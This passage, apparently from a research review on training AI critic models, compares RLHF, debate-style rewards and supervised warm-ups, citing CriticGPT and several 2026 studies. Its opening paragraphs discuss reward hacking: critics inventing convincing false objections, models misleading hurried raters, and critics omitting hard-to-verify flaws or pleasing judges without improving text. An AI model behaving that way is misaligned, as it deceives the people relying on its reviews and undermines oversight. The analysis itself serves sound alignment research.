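If raters can't tell a false objection from a true one, both earn the same reward. Question-answering models have learned through RLHF to mislead hurried evaluators, and a critic could learn in the same way to make false objections sound convincing. Saunders and colleagues warned in 2022 that people may not be able to tell a misleading critique of a good answer from a good critique of a poor one.

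Suppose a critic earns 1 point when a rater accepts its objection, loses 1 when the rater rejects it, and gets 0 for not objecting. If raters accept 60% of its false objections to sound texts, inventing a flaw earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, which is better than not objecting. If the penalty is raised to 4 points, inventing a flaw loses 1 point on average (0.6 − 1.6 = −1). But a true objection that raters accept 75% of the time then also loses 0.25 points on average. The critic would learn to leave out flaws that are hard to verify, which are probably the ones reviewers most need help with.

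CriticGPT made up fewer problems than ChatGPT, which is fairly reassuring. But the contractors who counted these problems came from the same pool as those whose ratings trained it. If CriticGPT had learned to invent bugs that these contractors believed, they would have missed them. McAleese and colleagues also caution that critics may introduce new, consistent biases into human ratings while removing others.

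*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared rewarding a critic model for being right with rewarding it for convincing a judge model. The critic assessed another model's solutions, for which the researchers knew the right answers. When they rewarded it for giving correct verdicts itself, it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. Persuading this judge was evidently hard, even when the critic argued for the truth. That makes it somewhat less likely that a critic would quickly learn to persuade the judge of falsehoods, but the experiment did not test this, because the critic earned nothing for convincing the judge of something false. Developers can't limit the reward to true objections when they don't know which objections are true.

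If a critic is rewarded when its critiques lead to better revisions, no rater has to judge whether the critiques are convincing. But someone still has to judge the revised text, and the critic could learn to recommend changes that appeal to the judge without improving the text.

### Where supervised fine-tuning fits now

Many recent projects use imitation as a warm-up for reinforcement learning. When Yang and colleagues skipped it, their table critic produced malformed output, such as repeated tags around its verdict. They also expected imitation to pass on useful habits from a stronger model. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) starts with supervised training on selected critiques to give the model a basic ability to criticise. In *ReCrit* (2026), the warm-up only stabilises the format, and reinforcement learning is supposed to teach the rest. Stahl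 and colleagues' story critics had no supervised warm-up on critiques, so a model that already follows instructions well may not need one.

Imitation can still teach more than the format. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) fine-tuned a model on critiques it had generated itself and tested it on a mathematics competition with only 30 problems. Accuracy rose from 23.3% before the critiques to 33.3% after them. The critiques led to four corrections (13.3% of the problems) and spoiled one right answer (3.3%). Training on critiques from a stronger model worked better. Du and colleagues trained their 2026 critic by imitation alone, but list the lack of reinforcement learning as a limitation.

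The main alternative to training a critic is to prompt a strong general-purpose model. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining computation to find as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT did without its search. This rough extrapolation suggests that specialised training helped a lot at the time. As general-purpose models improve, training by imitation adds less. In the earlier work on factual errors in summaries, Llama 3 with no training as a critic did almost as well as a Llama 2 trained for the task.

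The 2026 comparisons gave mixed results. The story critic trained for actionability beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.82 points in constructiveness, but Gemma was already 0.36 points ahead before that training, so training accounts for only part of the lead. In Stahl and colleagues' study, the panel of language models ranked the Llama and Qwen versions trained with all three rewards behind Gemini on two of the three story collections. A small trained critic can beat a stronger general model on the task it was trained for, but prompting the stronger model may be better for a new writer or a new kind of text.
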